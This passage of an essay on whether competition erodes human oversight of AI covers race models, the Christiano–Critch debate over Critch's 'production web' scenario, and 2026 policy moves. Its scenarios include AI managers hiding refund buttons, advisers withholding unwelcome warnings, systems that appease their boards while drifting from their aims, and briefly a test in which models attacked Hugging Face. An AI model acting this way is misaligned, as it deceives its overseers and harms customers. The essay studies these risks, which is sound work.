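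Workers don't always check either. In a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans for Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review what AI produces before using it. Resume Now sells help with writing CVs, so its survey deserves less weight than ISACA's.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for the view that checking AI is profitable. It compared ordinary firms with "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of their operating profit and significant value to AI. The high performers were more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions by AI. But only 92 respondents came from such firms. These firms also use AI for more tasks, so they may have more to check. They spend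 more on AI and have more committed leaders, either of which could explain their profits.

None of these surveys shows whether firms check AI less when competition is stronger. Better evidence on that question comes from industries where firms have long paid for inspections.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

In many places, car owners must have their exhaust emissions tested and can choose which private garage does it. The owner wants the car to pass, while the public wants the garage to find cars that pollute too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

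Garages have a motive to be lenient because failing a car can lose them a customer. Suppose an honest garage tests the emissions of 1,000 cars a year and fails 100. Perhaps 5 of those 100 owners will go elsewhere next time if there is no other garage nearby, but 50 might if there are several on the same street. Competition then makes leniency worth ten times as much to the garage, without making the air any cleaner. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that this pressure is especially strong where rules limit price competition, because leniency is one of the few other things a garage can offer.

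Credit ratings have a similar problem. A company that wants to borrow pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to compete with them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch expanded, the older agencies' ratings went up, corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded, and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The poorer predictions suggest that the ratings had become less accurate, whereas higher ratings alone could have meant that borrowers had become safer.

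However, Fitch did not expand at random, and it may have gained customers in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, accounted for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This makes the credit-rating evidence weaker than the evidence from emissions tests, where garages also lost customers whose cars they failed, as the explanation predicts.

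The effect may depend on who the new competitor is and how closely regulators are watching. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS itself seems to have been lenient to win business, and greater regulatory pressure made agencies less likely to inflate ratings for this purpose.

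Firms that sell checks on AI could face the same temptation. If the grocery chain must have its AI manager audited each year and may choose the auditor, it will probably prefer one that rarely finds anything. Anthropic pays Accenture as its outside evaluator, which creates a similar conflict of interest, although Anthropic asked for the evaluation and may want to hear bad news. The chain has much less reason to want a lenient auditor if it wants to know whether the manager is wasting the chain's money.

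### Why flying became safer

Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer. In the 1920s, many American pilots who made their living from stunts and short pleasure flights opposed federal rules. Aircraft manufacturers asked for the rules because people would not buy tickets if they associated flying with death, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the federal government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules. The accident rate fell during the 1930s, but aircraft and navigation were also improving, so the rules don't explain the whole decline.

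The manufacturers' request made commercial sense because one company's crash could frighten passengers away from all of them. A common standard protected careful firms from the damage caused by a careless competitor. It also let each firm spend money on safety without worrying that its rivals would save money by not doing the same.

Airlines later learned to find dangers before they caused accidents. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that analysts study recorder data from every flight, not only the ones that crash. They can see, for instance, that approaches to a certain runway are becoming too fast. Pilots and other workers can also report problems anonymously and without punishment. This oversight improves as airlines fly more, because each flight adds data that can make other flights safer.

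Aviation has also been cautious about AI. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) found limited evidence of a race to the bottom among aviation companies and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Gupta's *Research summary* (2020) describes a measured approach that starts with uses where safety does not depend on the AI. Hunt also identified important differences between the industries: AI systems change much faster than aircraft, and machine-learning models are harder to understand than traditional software. An aircraft that takes two years to certify can be expected to fly for decades, but an AI manager may be out of date before a review that long is finished.

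### When a firm's own interest is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that firms have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because a poorly controlled system will make too many errors to be worth using. They expect businesses to demand audits, monitoring and ways to stop AI systems, and they expect controlling AI to become a large part of people's jobs. Self-driving cars fit this argument well. Waymo built a good safety record and expanded. Cruise lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later stopped funding the service.

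Businesses that buy an AI system have a strong commercial reason to control it when its failures harm them and they can notice those failures and trace them to the system. For example, when a self-driving car hits somebody, the accident harms the operator's business, everyone can see it, and investigators can usually trace it to the car.

| What the check looks for | Who chooses the checker | Who suffers from a missed fault | How easy it is to notice and trace |
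|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty exhaust | The car's owner | People who breathe the air | Very hard |
| A risky borrower | The borrower | Investors | Hard until the borrower defaults |
| An unsafe aircraft | The authorities | Passengers and the airline | Easy after a crash, with data from every flight |
| A command that deletes data | The firm that uses the agent | Mostly the same firm | Usually easy |
| Hidden refund buttons | The grocery chain | Mostly its customers | Hard |

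The fourth row explains why so many programmers accept Anthropic's automatic check. At Anthropic, the check stopped Claude from shutting down work, which would have taken hundreds of graphics processors away from training runs. Anthropic would have borne the loss and discovered it quickly, so it had a strong reason to prevent the mistake. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the check because repeated permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass safeguards altogether.

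Suppose a check on the grocery chain's AI manager would prevent harm worth *L* a year. The owners bear a share *s* of that harm and have a probability *v* of noticing it and tracing it to the manager, so roughly *L* × *s* × *v* of the harm can influence their decision. If the manager wastes $1 million a year on bad orders, the owners bear all of it, and with an 80% chance of finding the cause, a check is worth $800,000 to them. If hidden refund buttons cost customers $1 million, the owners might lose $200,000 in future sales and have a 25% chance of finding out why, so a check is worth $50,000 to them. If each check cost $200,000, they would pay for the one on orders but not the one on refunds, even though both prevent the same amount of harm.

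Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets can fail when other people bear the cost, and they look to regulation in such cases. A law that made the chain repay its customers in full would raise *s* to 1, and the check on refunds would then be worth $250,000. A public record of complaints might also raise *v*.

Even a firm that would bear the whole loss from skipping a check may skip it if competition could take its business before the loss arrives. Suppose neglected refrigerators take three years to fail. Owners who expect to lose their customers to a cheaper rival within two years have little reason to keep a check that would save them money only in the third year.

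## Would states keep costly oversight when rivals might not?

A government can order every grocery chain in the country to check its AI manager, and then no chain loses customers by being careful. Nobody can give such an order to governments, so a cautious country risks being overtaken, as Christiano warned in 2017. A careful state may also fear losing a war, which is worse than the bankruptcy a careful chain may face if it falls behind.

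This fear supports a common argument against safety rules. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it, military superiority has traditionally brought security, so slowing down for safety checks makes a country vulnerable. The argument works if the main danger comes from the rival. But if the technology itself can cause a disaster that harms both countries, a state that hurries to protect itself may put itself in more danger.

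### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states that compete to be first to deploy a technology that gives a decisive military or political advantage. According to the survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races.

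Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it decides whether to deploy the technology, and in which version, then has a fixed chance of moving up a level. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A version one level weaker is safer, because the state understands it better. At level 3, the technology always works and can't cause a disaster. The winner receives 0 and the loser −*e*, where *e* again measures the enmity between them. After a disaster, both receive −1. Waiting for level 3 is like keeping full oversight, since the state gets a safe system but its rival may deploy first.

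Suppose both states are at level 2 and intend to wait. Each expects to lose half the time, so with an enmity of *e* its average loss is *e*/2. If one deploys the weaker version instead, it has a chance *p* of settling the race, which includes a chance *δ* of disaster. Deploying reduces the state's expected loss from being beaten by *p* × *e*/2 but adds an expected loss of *δ* from disaster. Both will therefore wait only if *e* × *p* ≤ 2*δ*. With *p* = 50% and *δ* = 5%, *e* can be at most 0.2, so the states wait only if they think losing is no more than a fifth as bad as a shared disaster. If safety research cuts *δ* to 1%, the limit falls to 0.04, and states with an enmity of 0.1 that would have waited before the research would now deploy.

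One of the paper's numerical examples sets *e* at 0.3 and the risk of the weaker version at 5%, and varies the risk of the most powerful version. One state starts a level ahead. The equations give these results for the least dangerous stable outcome:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 3.7% |
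| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version at once, and both use the most powerful one if they draw level | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 6% | Both use the most powerful version at once | 6.4% |

Researchers who reduced the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 16% would make a disaster more than four times as likely. Even if they reduced it to 6%, the race would be more dangerous than before they started. Economists call this risk compensation. It doesn't always cancel the whole gain in safety, and once states are using the most powerful version anyway, each further improvement makes the race safer. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have taken the risk anyway.

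These percentages depend on invented values, and real knowledge doesn't come in three steps. But the mechanism applies to oversight. Stafford and colleagues observed that the major powers had held back from fully autonomous weapons because they feared that machines without a human in the loop would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough, even though substantial risks remain. Christiano wanted a low alignment tax so that less would depend on laws and treaties. The model suggests that a technique with a low alignment tax could lead states to hand over decisions they would otherwise have kept, if it removes only part of the danger.

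### States that fall behind

A state that is behind has a further reason to take risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are highly adversarial, a weaker but fairly capable state will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A weaker state will wait if it could not win even by cutting corners, or if it can tolerate its rival's victory. Stafford and colleagues doubted, for instance, that Britain would give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon.

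People behaved similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their attitude to risk explained only part of their behaviour. The participants had no generals or voters to answer to, but the result makes it less likely that the danger from a frustrated rival is just an artefact of the equations.

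Other models help show when states might hold back. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races for dangerous military technology and finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that can enforce itself, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the weaker state agrees in exchange not to pursue one kind of technology. The leader has a reason to offer this only if its rival isn't too close behind. But RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the race to artificial general intelligence, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

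### Could a handful of powers make a deal?

In 2021, Carl Shulman and Andrew Critch, a researcher who studies how multiple AI systems and institutions interact, disagreed about this in an online discussion. Critch had imagined companies whose boards regularly meet with an automated chief executive to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the companies down, so the boards tell the system to carry on without them. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping the meetings, but they never reach an agreement.

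Shulman thought governments would intervene. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, and that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. The leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman argued they are few enough to bargain with one another, and powerful enough to accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller actors.

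Shulman also argued that AI systems aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe would warn leaders that conflict or unregulated AI havens would probably kill them and everyone else. He therefore expected governments to act as they have about nuclear war, where leaders save their own lives by holding back, rather than as they have about climate change.

How large an alignment tax the powers could bear depends on whom they are competing with. If a bloc has ten times as much computing power as the nearest smaller actor, it can bear a tax of up to 900% in computing and still match that actor. If the United States has 1.5 times as much as China, it can bear at most 50% before China draws level. With equal resources, neither can bear any tax without falling behind, unless the other bears one too. Shulman's argument about size therefore applies to competition with small countries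 and companies, while whether the great powers keep costly oversight when competing with each other depends on the bargain between them.

Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and how safe its economic activity is for humans, until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen significantly over about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing for regulation.

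Critch describes a slow process in which some people inside one country come to prefer efficient business to human control. The change is too small to prompt an emergency summit, but it makes the country more productive, and its rival allows the same change to keep up. Christiano asked why people who only want power would outcompete people who care about human welfare but invest just as much. Critch replied that the second group can often gain influence most easily by investing in the first group or copying it. Christiano accepted that this would help the first group once it was ahead, but still didn't see how that group would get ahead.

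| | Shulman | Critch |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders notice | A threat to their own lives, forecast in time | Many small losses of control, none of them alarming |
| How their AI systems behave | Honestly enough to warn of a catastrophe | Well enough for each owner to keep using them |
| Who decides the outcome | A few governments that can force others to comply | Firms and groups inside each country |
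| What carelessness gains | Too little to threaten the great powers' lead | A little each year, which adds up |

The two disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Shulman thought the United States and China probably wouldn't wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he granted that they might, even with aligned advisers. He also said the balance could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

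Another participant proposed a case between the two positions, in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to serve them but bargain badly. The systems make hair-trigger threats, convince their leaders that this is the best strategy, and start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and expected AI that powerful to foresee the risk. The participant answered that leaders might wrongly trust a system with a crisis because it had done well at other work.

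Shulman's case is persuasive for a sudden catastrophe that honest AI advisers can foresee. It is weaker for a proxy-optimising economy, where there may be no single catastrophe to forecast. Developers who train advisers on whether officials like their advice may produce advisers that withhold unwelcome warnings. Shulman also assumes, as in his reply to Christiano, that people already have fairly well aligned AI, and a race could prevent that.

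### What governments did in 2026

President Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI down. He wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as Mills reported. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said in the speech that the technology had some bad elements that people must manage very carefully.

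Trump's government has so far preferred promises to rules. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It could still help if the auditors' findings let each company see that the others are also bearing the cost of oversight, but it doesn't bind any Chinese developer.

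The dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026 shows that a state can also press companies to weaken safeguards. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours, though it said it had kept similar limits. Anthropic went to court.

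The department said it had no plans for either use, and it objected to a private company setting the terms. It may therefore have cared more about who decides than about removing people from decisions. Either way, Anthropic lost a customer by keeping a safeguard, and a competitor was ready to supply the department instead.

Shulman's prediction that great powers would talk has held up better. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the subject superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping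 human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Nine days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported, in more general terms, that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

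This is more than sceptics of cooperation might have expected from two rivals within one year. But exchanging test methods requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of how large an alignment tax either country would accept. Keeping people in military decisions is a real sacrifice, because a person takes longer than a machine to approve a strike. It is also very hard to verify, because a system that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. The officer may also approve everything, as many programmers do with Claude Code. And the two countries could disagree about what counts as "major".

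Competition continued, with the United States tightening its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Stafford and colleagues' model, the restrictions could make the race safer if they put China so far behind that it sees no chance of winning. If China stays capable but frustrated, they could give it more reason to cut corners. The restrictions are close to the opposite of the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader shares technology in return for restraint. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

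### Can a law make every competitor pay?

Within one market, a law can require every competitor to keep oversight, which voluntary promises can't. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, override its decisions and stop it. Businesses that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

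These duties would probably apply to the grocery chain if its AI manager assigned shifts based on how individual employees behave, which the Act treats as high-risk. A company that neglects them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, a whole year's profit for a chain that makes 3 cents on each dollar of sales. But the Act doesn't treat the design of a refund page as high-risk, so the AI manager could hide the refund button without triggering any of these duties. Consumer law might forbid hiding the button, but it wouldn't require anyone to check for it.

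The duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. A week before that date, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported in July. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards weren't ready, but it also presented the change as part of a programme to make European business more competitive. This is a mild case of what Christiano feared. The EU kept the law but delayed the cost of these duties by 16 months while competitors elsewhere moved ahead.

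In the United States, individual states have acted. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators have taken up a bill on the safety of advanced AI, SB 315. State rules can apply to developers based elsewhere that want customers in the state. But at its July rate of revenue, Anthropic earns $3 million in about 24 minutes, so a fine of that size wouldn't stop a developer that saw a large advantage in breaking the rules. Disclosure would have to influence developers mainly through customers, employees and courts.

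### Raising the price of computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager considered a different way to spread the cost in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. A government or a dominant supplier could change the price of computing power, which every developer has to buy. Developers in their model divide it between performance and safety:

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*  and  *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^−*θ*

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing power spent on performance (*p*) and on safety, and *s* is the odds that a developer avoids a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how well each scales. The exponent *θ* represents the safety tax, since a high *θ* makes safety much harder to achieve as performance rises.

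When developers are identical, more expensive computing makes AI safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. This condition is another form of Christiano's question about sublinear overhead, because keeping *s* constant while *X*ₚ grows requires *X*ₛ to grow in proportion to *X*ₚ^(*θβ*/*α*). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, the exponent is 1.5, so ten times as much computing for performance requires about 32 times as much for safety. A higher price then helps, because developers build smaller systems that are easier to make safe. If *θ* is 0.5 instead, the exponent is 0.5, and computing for safety only has to increase about threefold. A higher price then does harm, because it takes away computing that would have made the systems safer.

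Canale measured exponents below 1 for two faults. If the whole cost of oversight had an exponent below 1, a tax on computing would make AI more dangerous in this model. But his figures leave out the work of finding faults, so they don't show whether the price of computing should rise or fall.

A government could also charge developers different prices for computing. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others practically can't compete and the winner can spend its cheap computing on safety. But a moderate subsidy can make one more likely. Where safety is very hard to combine with performance, giving either developer computing at half price was worse than subsidising neither.

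Between countries, the large subsidy amounts to letting one country win, which the others would hardly accept. The result also assumes that developers care only about winning, and it fails if they value having powerful AI sooner for its own sake, as governments surely do. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer at many combinations of parameter values rather than proving them, so they may have missed exceptions.

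### What the rules miss

Foreign competitors can most easily avoid the cost of oversight in industries that trade across borders. The EU's duties apply to foreign suppliers that sell AI systems in Europe or whose systems produce results that people use there. They don't apply to a factory abroad that uses an unchecked AI manager and exports tinned tomatoes. European grocery chains compete mainly with one another, so they can all bear the cost of oversight, but European canneries may lose orders to such a factory. AI developers sell in every country, so they may also lose business to foreign rivals.

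Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are hard to regulate for a different reason. A law can still require a grocery chain to oversee such a model, because regulators can find the chain. It can do much less about a downloaded copy whose safeguards someone has removed. Computing prices affect whoever trains the model, but they matter less to someone running a copy, which takes far less computing power. Some governments also want open models to spread. At a recent summit of the BRICS countries, Xi proposed an open-source AI community that would give developing nations an alternative to costly Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran.

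A laboratory may never put on the market the systems it uses only for its own research. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service, and exempts purely military systems altogether. Yet the models that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test at OpenAI, and a model that helps to build its successor can give a developer its largest advantage before any customer sees it. A tax on computing would cover this work, because private experiments also need chips, but the tax collector could not tell from it whether the laboratory had used those chips for oversight or for speed.

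## Would cheap oversight end the competitive pressure to pursue proxies?

Laws, treaties and taxes on computing are ways to make competitors share the burden of oversight. Researchers might instead remove the burden, by making good oversight cost nothing extra. The hope that this would be enough rests on a short argument:

1. Firms use AI that pursues proxies because AI under good oversight costs more.
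2. If both cost the same, no firm gains anything by going without oversight.
3. Competition then no longer pushes firms towards proxies.

"Cost the same" refers to the whole alignment tax *T*, so the overseen system must be as capable as its rival, as cheap to run and ready as soon. Nobody has shown that this is possible for work that people struggle to judge. If it were, would firms stop using AI that pursues proxies?

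### Removing competition is different from removing the tax

In a 2018 interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, cautious people could stay on their own land and develop AI slowly. But most resources, including those in space, have no owner yet, so whoever develops technology faster gets more of them.

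He qualified this by saying that most people care a lot about having nicer things next year, and that many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if nobody forced them to hurry. He guessed that the problem might be a third as large without competition.

This was a rough guess, made in conversation, about the whole problem of AI that doesn't try to do what people want. It doesn't mean that free oversight would solve two-thirds of the problem. Suppose the grocery chain has no rivals, and oversight of its AI manager costs $2 million. The owners can afford it without losing customers, but they may prefer to keep the money. If the chain has many rivals and oversight is free, neither impatient owners nor their rivals save anything by skipping it.

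| | Oversight costs extra | Oversight is free |
|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | A firm gains by dropping oversight | A firm gains nothing by dropping it, but still has to please customers and investors who judge by proxies |
| No rivals | Impatient owners may skip it anyway (Christiano's third) | Owners choose oversight if they want what it gives them |

A zero alignment tax therefore also addresses much of the impatience in Christiano's remaining third. But firms would still compete, and they can do so on proxies.

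### What would owners do with free oversight?

A firm adopts oversight if the private benefit *B* to its owners exceeds the tax *T*. When *T* is zero, a benefit of one dollar is enough. But *B* can be negative, because some of the faults that oversight would remove make money for the owners.

Suppose oversight would stop the chain's AI manager from doing three things. The first is placing wasteful orders, which cost the chain $1 million a year. The second is skipping repairs, which saves $400,000 a year until the refrigerators fail in the third year, at a cost of $3 million. The third is hiding the refund button from customers, which lets the chain keep $1 million a year of their money but costs it $200,000 a year in sales.

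Some owners plan to keep the chain, so they count the effects over three years. Others plan to sell it after two years for ten times its reported annual profit, to a buyer who doesn't know about the faults.

| Fault avoided | Benefit to owners who keep the chain | Benefit to owners who sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful orders | $3 million | $12 million |
| Skipped repairs | $1.8 million | −$4.8 million |
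| Hidden refund buttons | −$2.4 million | −$9.6 million |

If each check costs $2 million over the whole period, the owners who keep the chain pay only for the check on orders, but if checks are free, they add the one on repairs. Cheap oversight has the hoped-for effect on these owners because they wanted well-kept refrigerators all along and the price put them off.

Nobody listed in the table wants the refund button restored. The owners who plan to sell don't want the repairs either, because their income depends on reported profit. They would accept free oversight and use it to push the manager towards the proxy. Their overseer would report an expensive repair as a fault, but not the refund trick. The manager could be perfectly intent-aligned, since it would be trying to do exactly what its owners want.

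Outsiders can use cheap oversight too, which is a better reason for hope. A buyer whose AI auditor could inspect every refrigerator for almost nothing wouldn't pay ten times profit for a business if that profit came from skipping repairs. A customer who loses $5 a year to the refund trick won't pay $20 to investigate it, but she may let her AI assistant look into it for free. If enough customers then leave, *B* becomes positive and the chain has a reason to show the button.

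Whether cheap oversight would end this pressure depends on what the overseer can inspect. A customer's assistant can test a chain's refund page, but it can't see the maintenance records unless the chain shares them. Competition may help, because a chain with nothing to hide can invite inspection and win customers from one that refuses.

### Critch's production web

The table assumes that owners keep control of what their AI managers do. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition might take that control away.

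In his main story, companies buy software that studies their cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that automate pull ahead of the rest and begin to trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their human workers, giving them very generous retirement packages, and sell people abundant goods at very low prices.

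Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Board members can't tell whether their own companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Nobody can prove harm in court, because consumers are better off than ever. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

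Critch then gives two more versions with different details but the same ending. In the second, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how each company benefits society. Some countries relax these demands to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

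Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Similarly, he thinks aligning one AI system or shutting down one company may not be enough to prevent the disaster. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and also reducing the competitive pressure to produce.

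### Is a system that needs daily checks aligned?

In a long discussion with Critch, Christiano objected that the story leaves out the most important step, which is why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not why shareholders stop receiving the proceeds. If food and oxygen became desperately scarce, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity, and an aligned chief executive would tell the board what was going wrong.

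Another participant answered that companies usually try to raise their share price, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. Someone who owns shares in a chemical company may also drink the water it pollutes. The same difficulty arises with the grocery owners who plan to sell.

Critch answered that the board has already given up the meetings where such a conversation would happen, to keep pace with its rivals. While the meetings lasted, the board's comments kept the system better aligned. The system may warn that its decisions will now match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Critch noted that antitrust law may prevent boards from agreeing to bring the meetings back.

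Christiano replied that this system was misaligned from the start. A system that keeps the board satisfied while drifting further from what the board really wants is a standard example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them when you ask. If your only protection is to check on that person every day, the problem is the person, and checking more often wouldn't fix it.

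Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano meant intent alignment, while Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If an automated chief executive makes a million decisions a year and has a 99.99% chance of getting each one right, it will almost certainly get some wrong.

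However, this calculation shows only that there would be errors, about 100 a year on average. The company fails only if one of them is disastrous or if they build on one another. A system that is trying to help will look for its own errors and correct many of them. Critch considered that Christiano might be relying on this kind of self-correction, but doubted that it would work for systems that start far from perfect alignment.

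### How reliable does a company need its AI to be?

Christiano thought that once people can align an AI system with its user, the extra cost of preserving human values is extremely low. He thought competition would then wear those values away far too slowly to matter, as in his calculation about savings rates. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he expected coordination failures to add a high cost.

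Critch also feared that the parts of the economy devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than the countries they belong to, because simple aims are easier to share than complicated human values. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that if American and Chinese manufacturers make the same product, an American firm that gives its know-how to Chinese firms will lose to one that sells it, and selling is also better for the United States. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. That is true, but Christiano's argument is stronger. The shareholders of both monopolies would gain too, so Critch's reply doesn't explain how shareholders would lose control.

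He also found an inconsistency. Critch had previously argued that reliability was companies' main consideration in deploying a technology, but in the production web they adopt less reliably aligned systems because these are more capable, and the owners end up with nothing. Critch answered that companies require reliability only up to a threshold. He thought a company would by default ask whether a system is reliable enough to maintain or increase the company's own advantage, not whether it is reliable enough for a world economy that keeps people alive.

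This is Critch's strongest point against the argument from cheap oversight, and it doesn't depend on the rest of his story. Firms already behave somewhat like this. Software companies gladly adopt Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code, and that check protects their own data but not their customers' refunds. Cheaper reliability encourages a firm to buy more of it, but only the kinds that benefit the firm.

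Critch concluded that an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and governments can bargain than by lowering the overhead of alignment, since technology companies already want their systems to obey them. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story try to make their systems obey and fail. He thought alignment research was the easiest way to lower the overhead. Vanessa Kosoy added that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate. Rohin Shah thought the story needed failures of both alignment and bargaining, and would no longer be very plausible if people largely fixed either one. He guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical research.

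### Are the checks slow, or are the people slow?

One reader of the debate traced the disagreement between Christiano and Critch to why check-ins are a burden. Christiano may expect them to become harder as AI becomes more capable, until checking a system takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training it. In that case, the burden comes from unsolved alignment, and research could remove it. Critch may expect that a small team could do a check-in within a couple of days, however capable the system becomes. The burden would then come from the delay, because a couple of days is too long when rivals act within seconds.

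Better alignment can reduce how often a board has to make decisions, though it can't make the board think faster. Suppose the grocery chain's AI manager makes a million decisions a year, and the board needs a day to answer a question. If every decision has to wait for the board, the chain will go out of business. A manager that understands what the board cares about could refer ten important and irreversible decisions to it each year and make the other 999,990 without waiting. The board could review those afterwards while the manager kept working.

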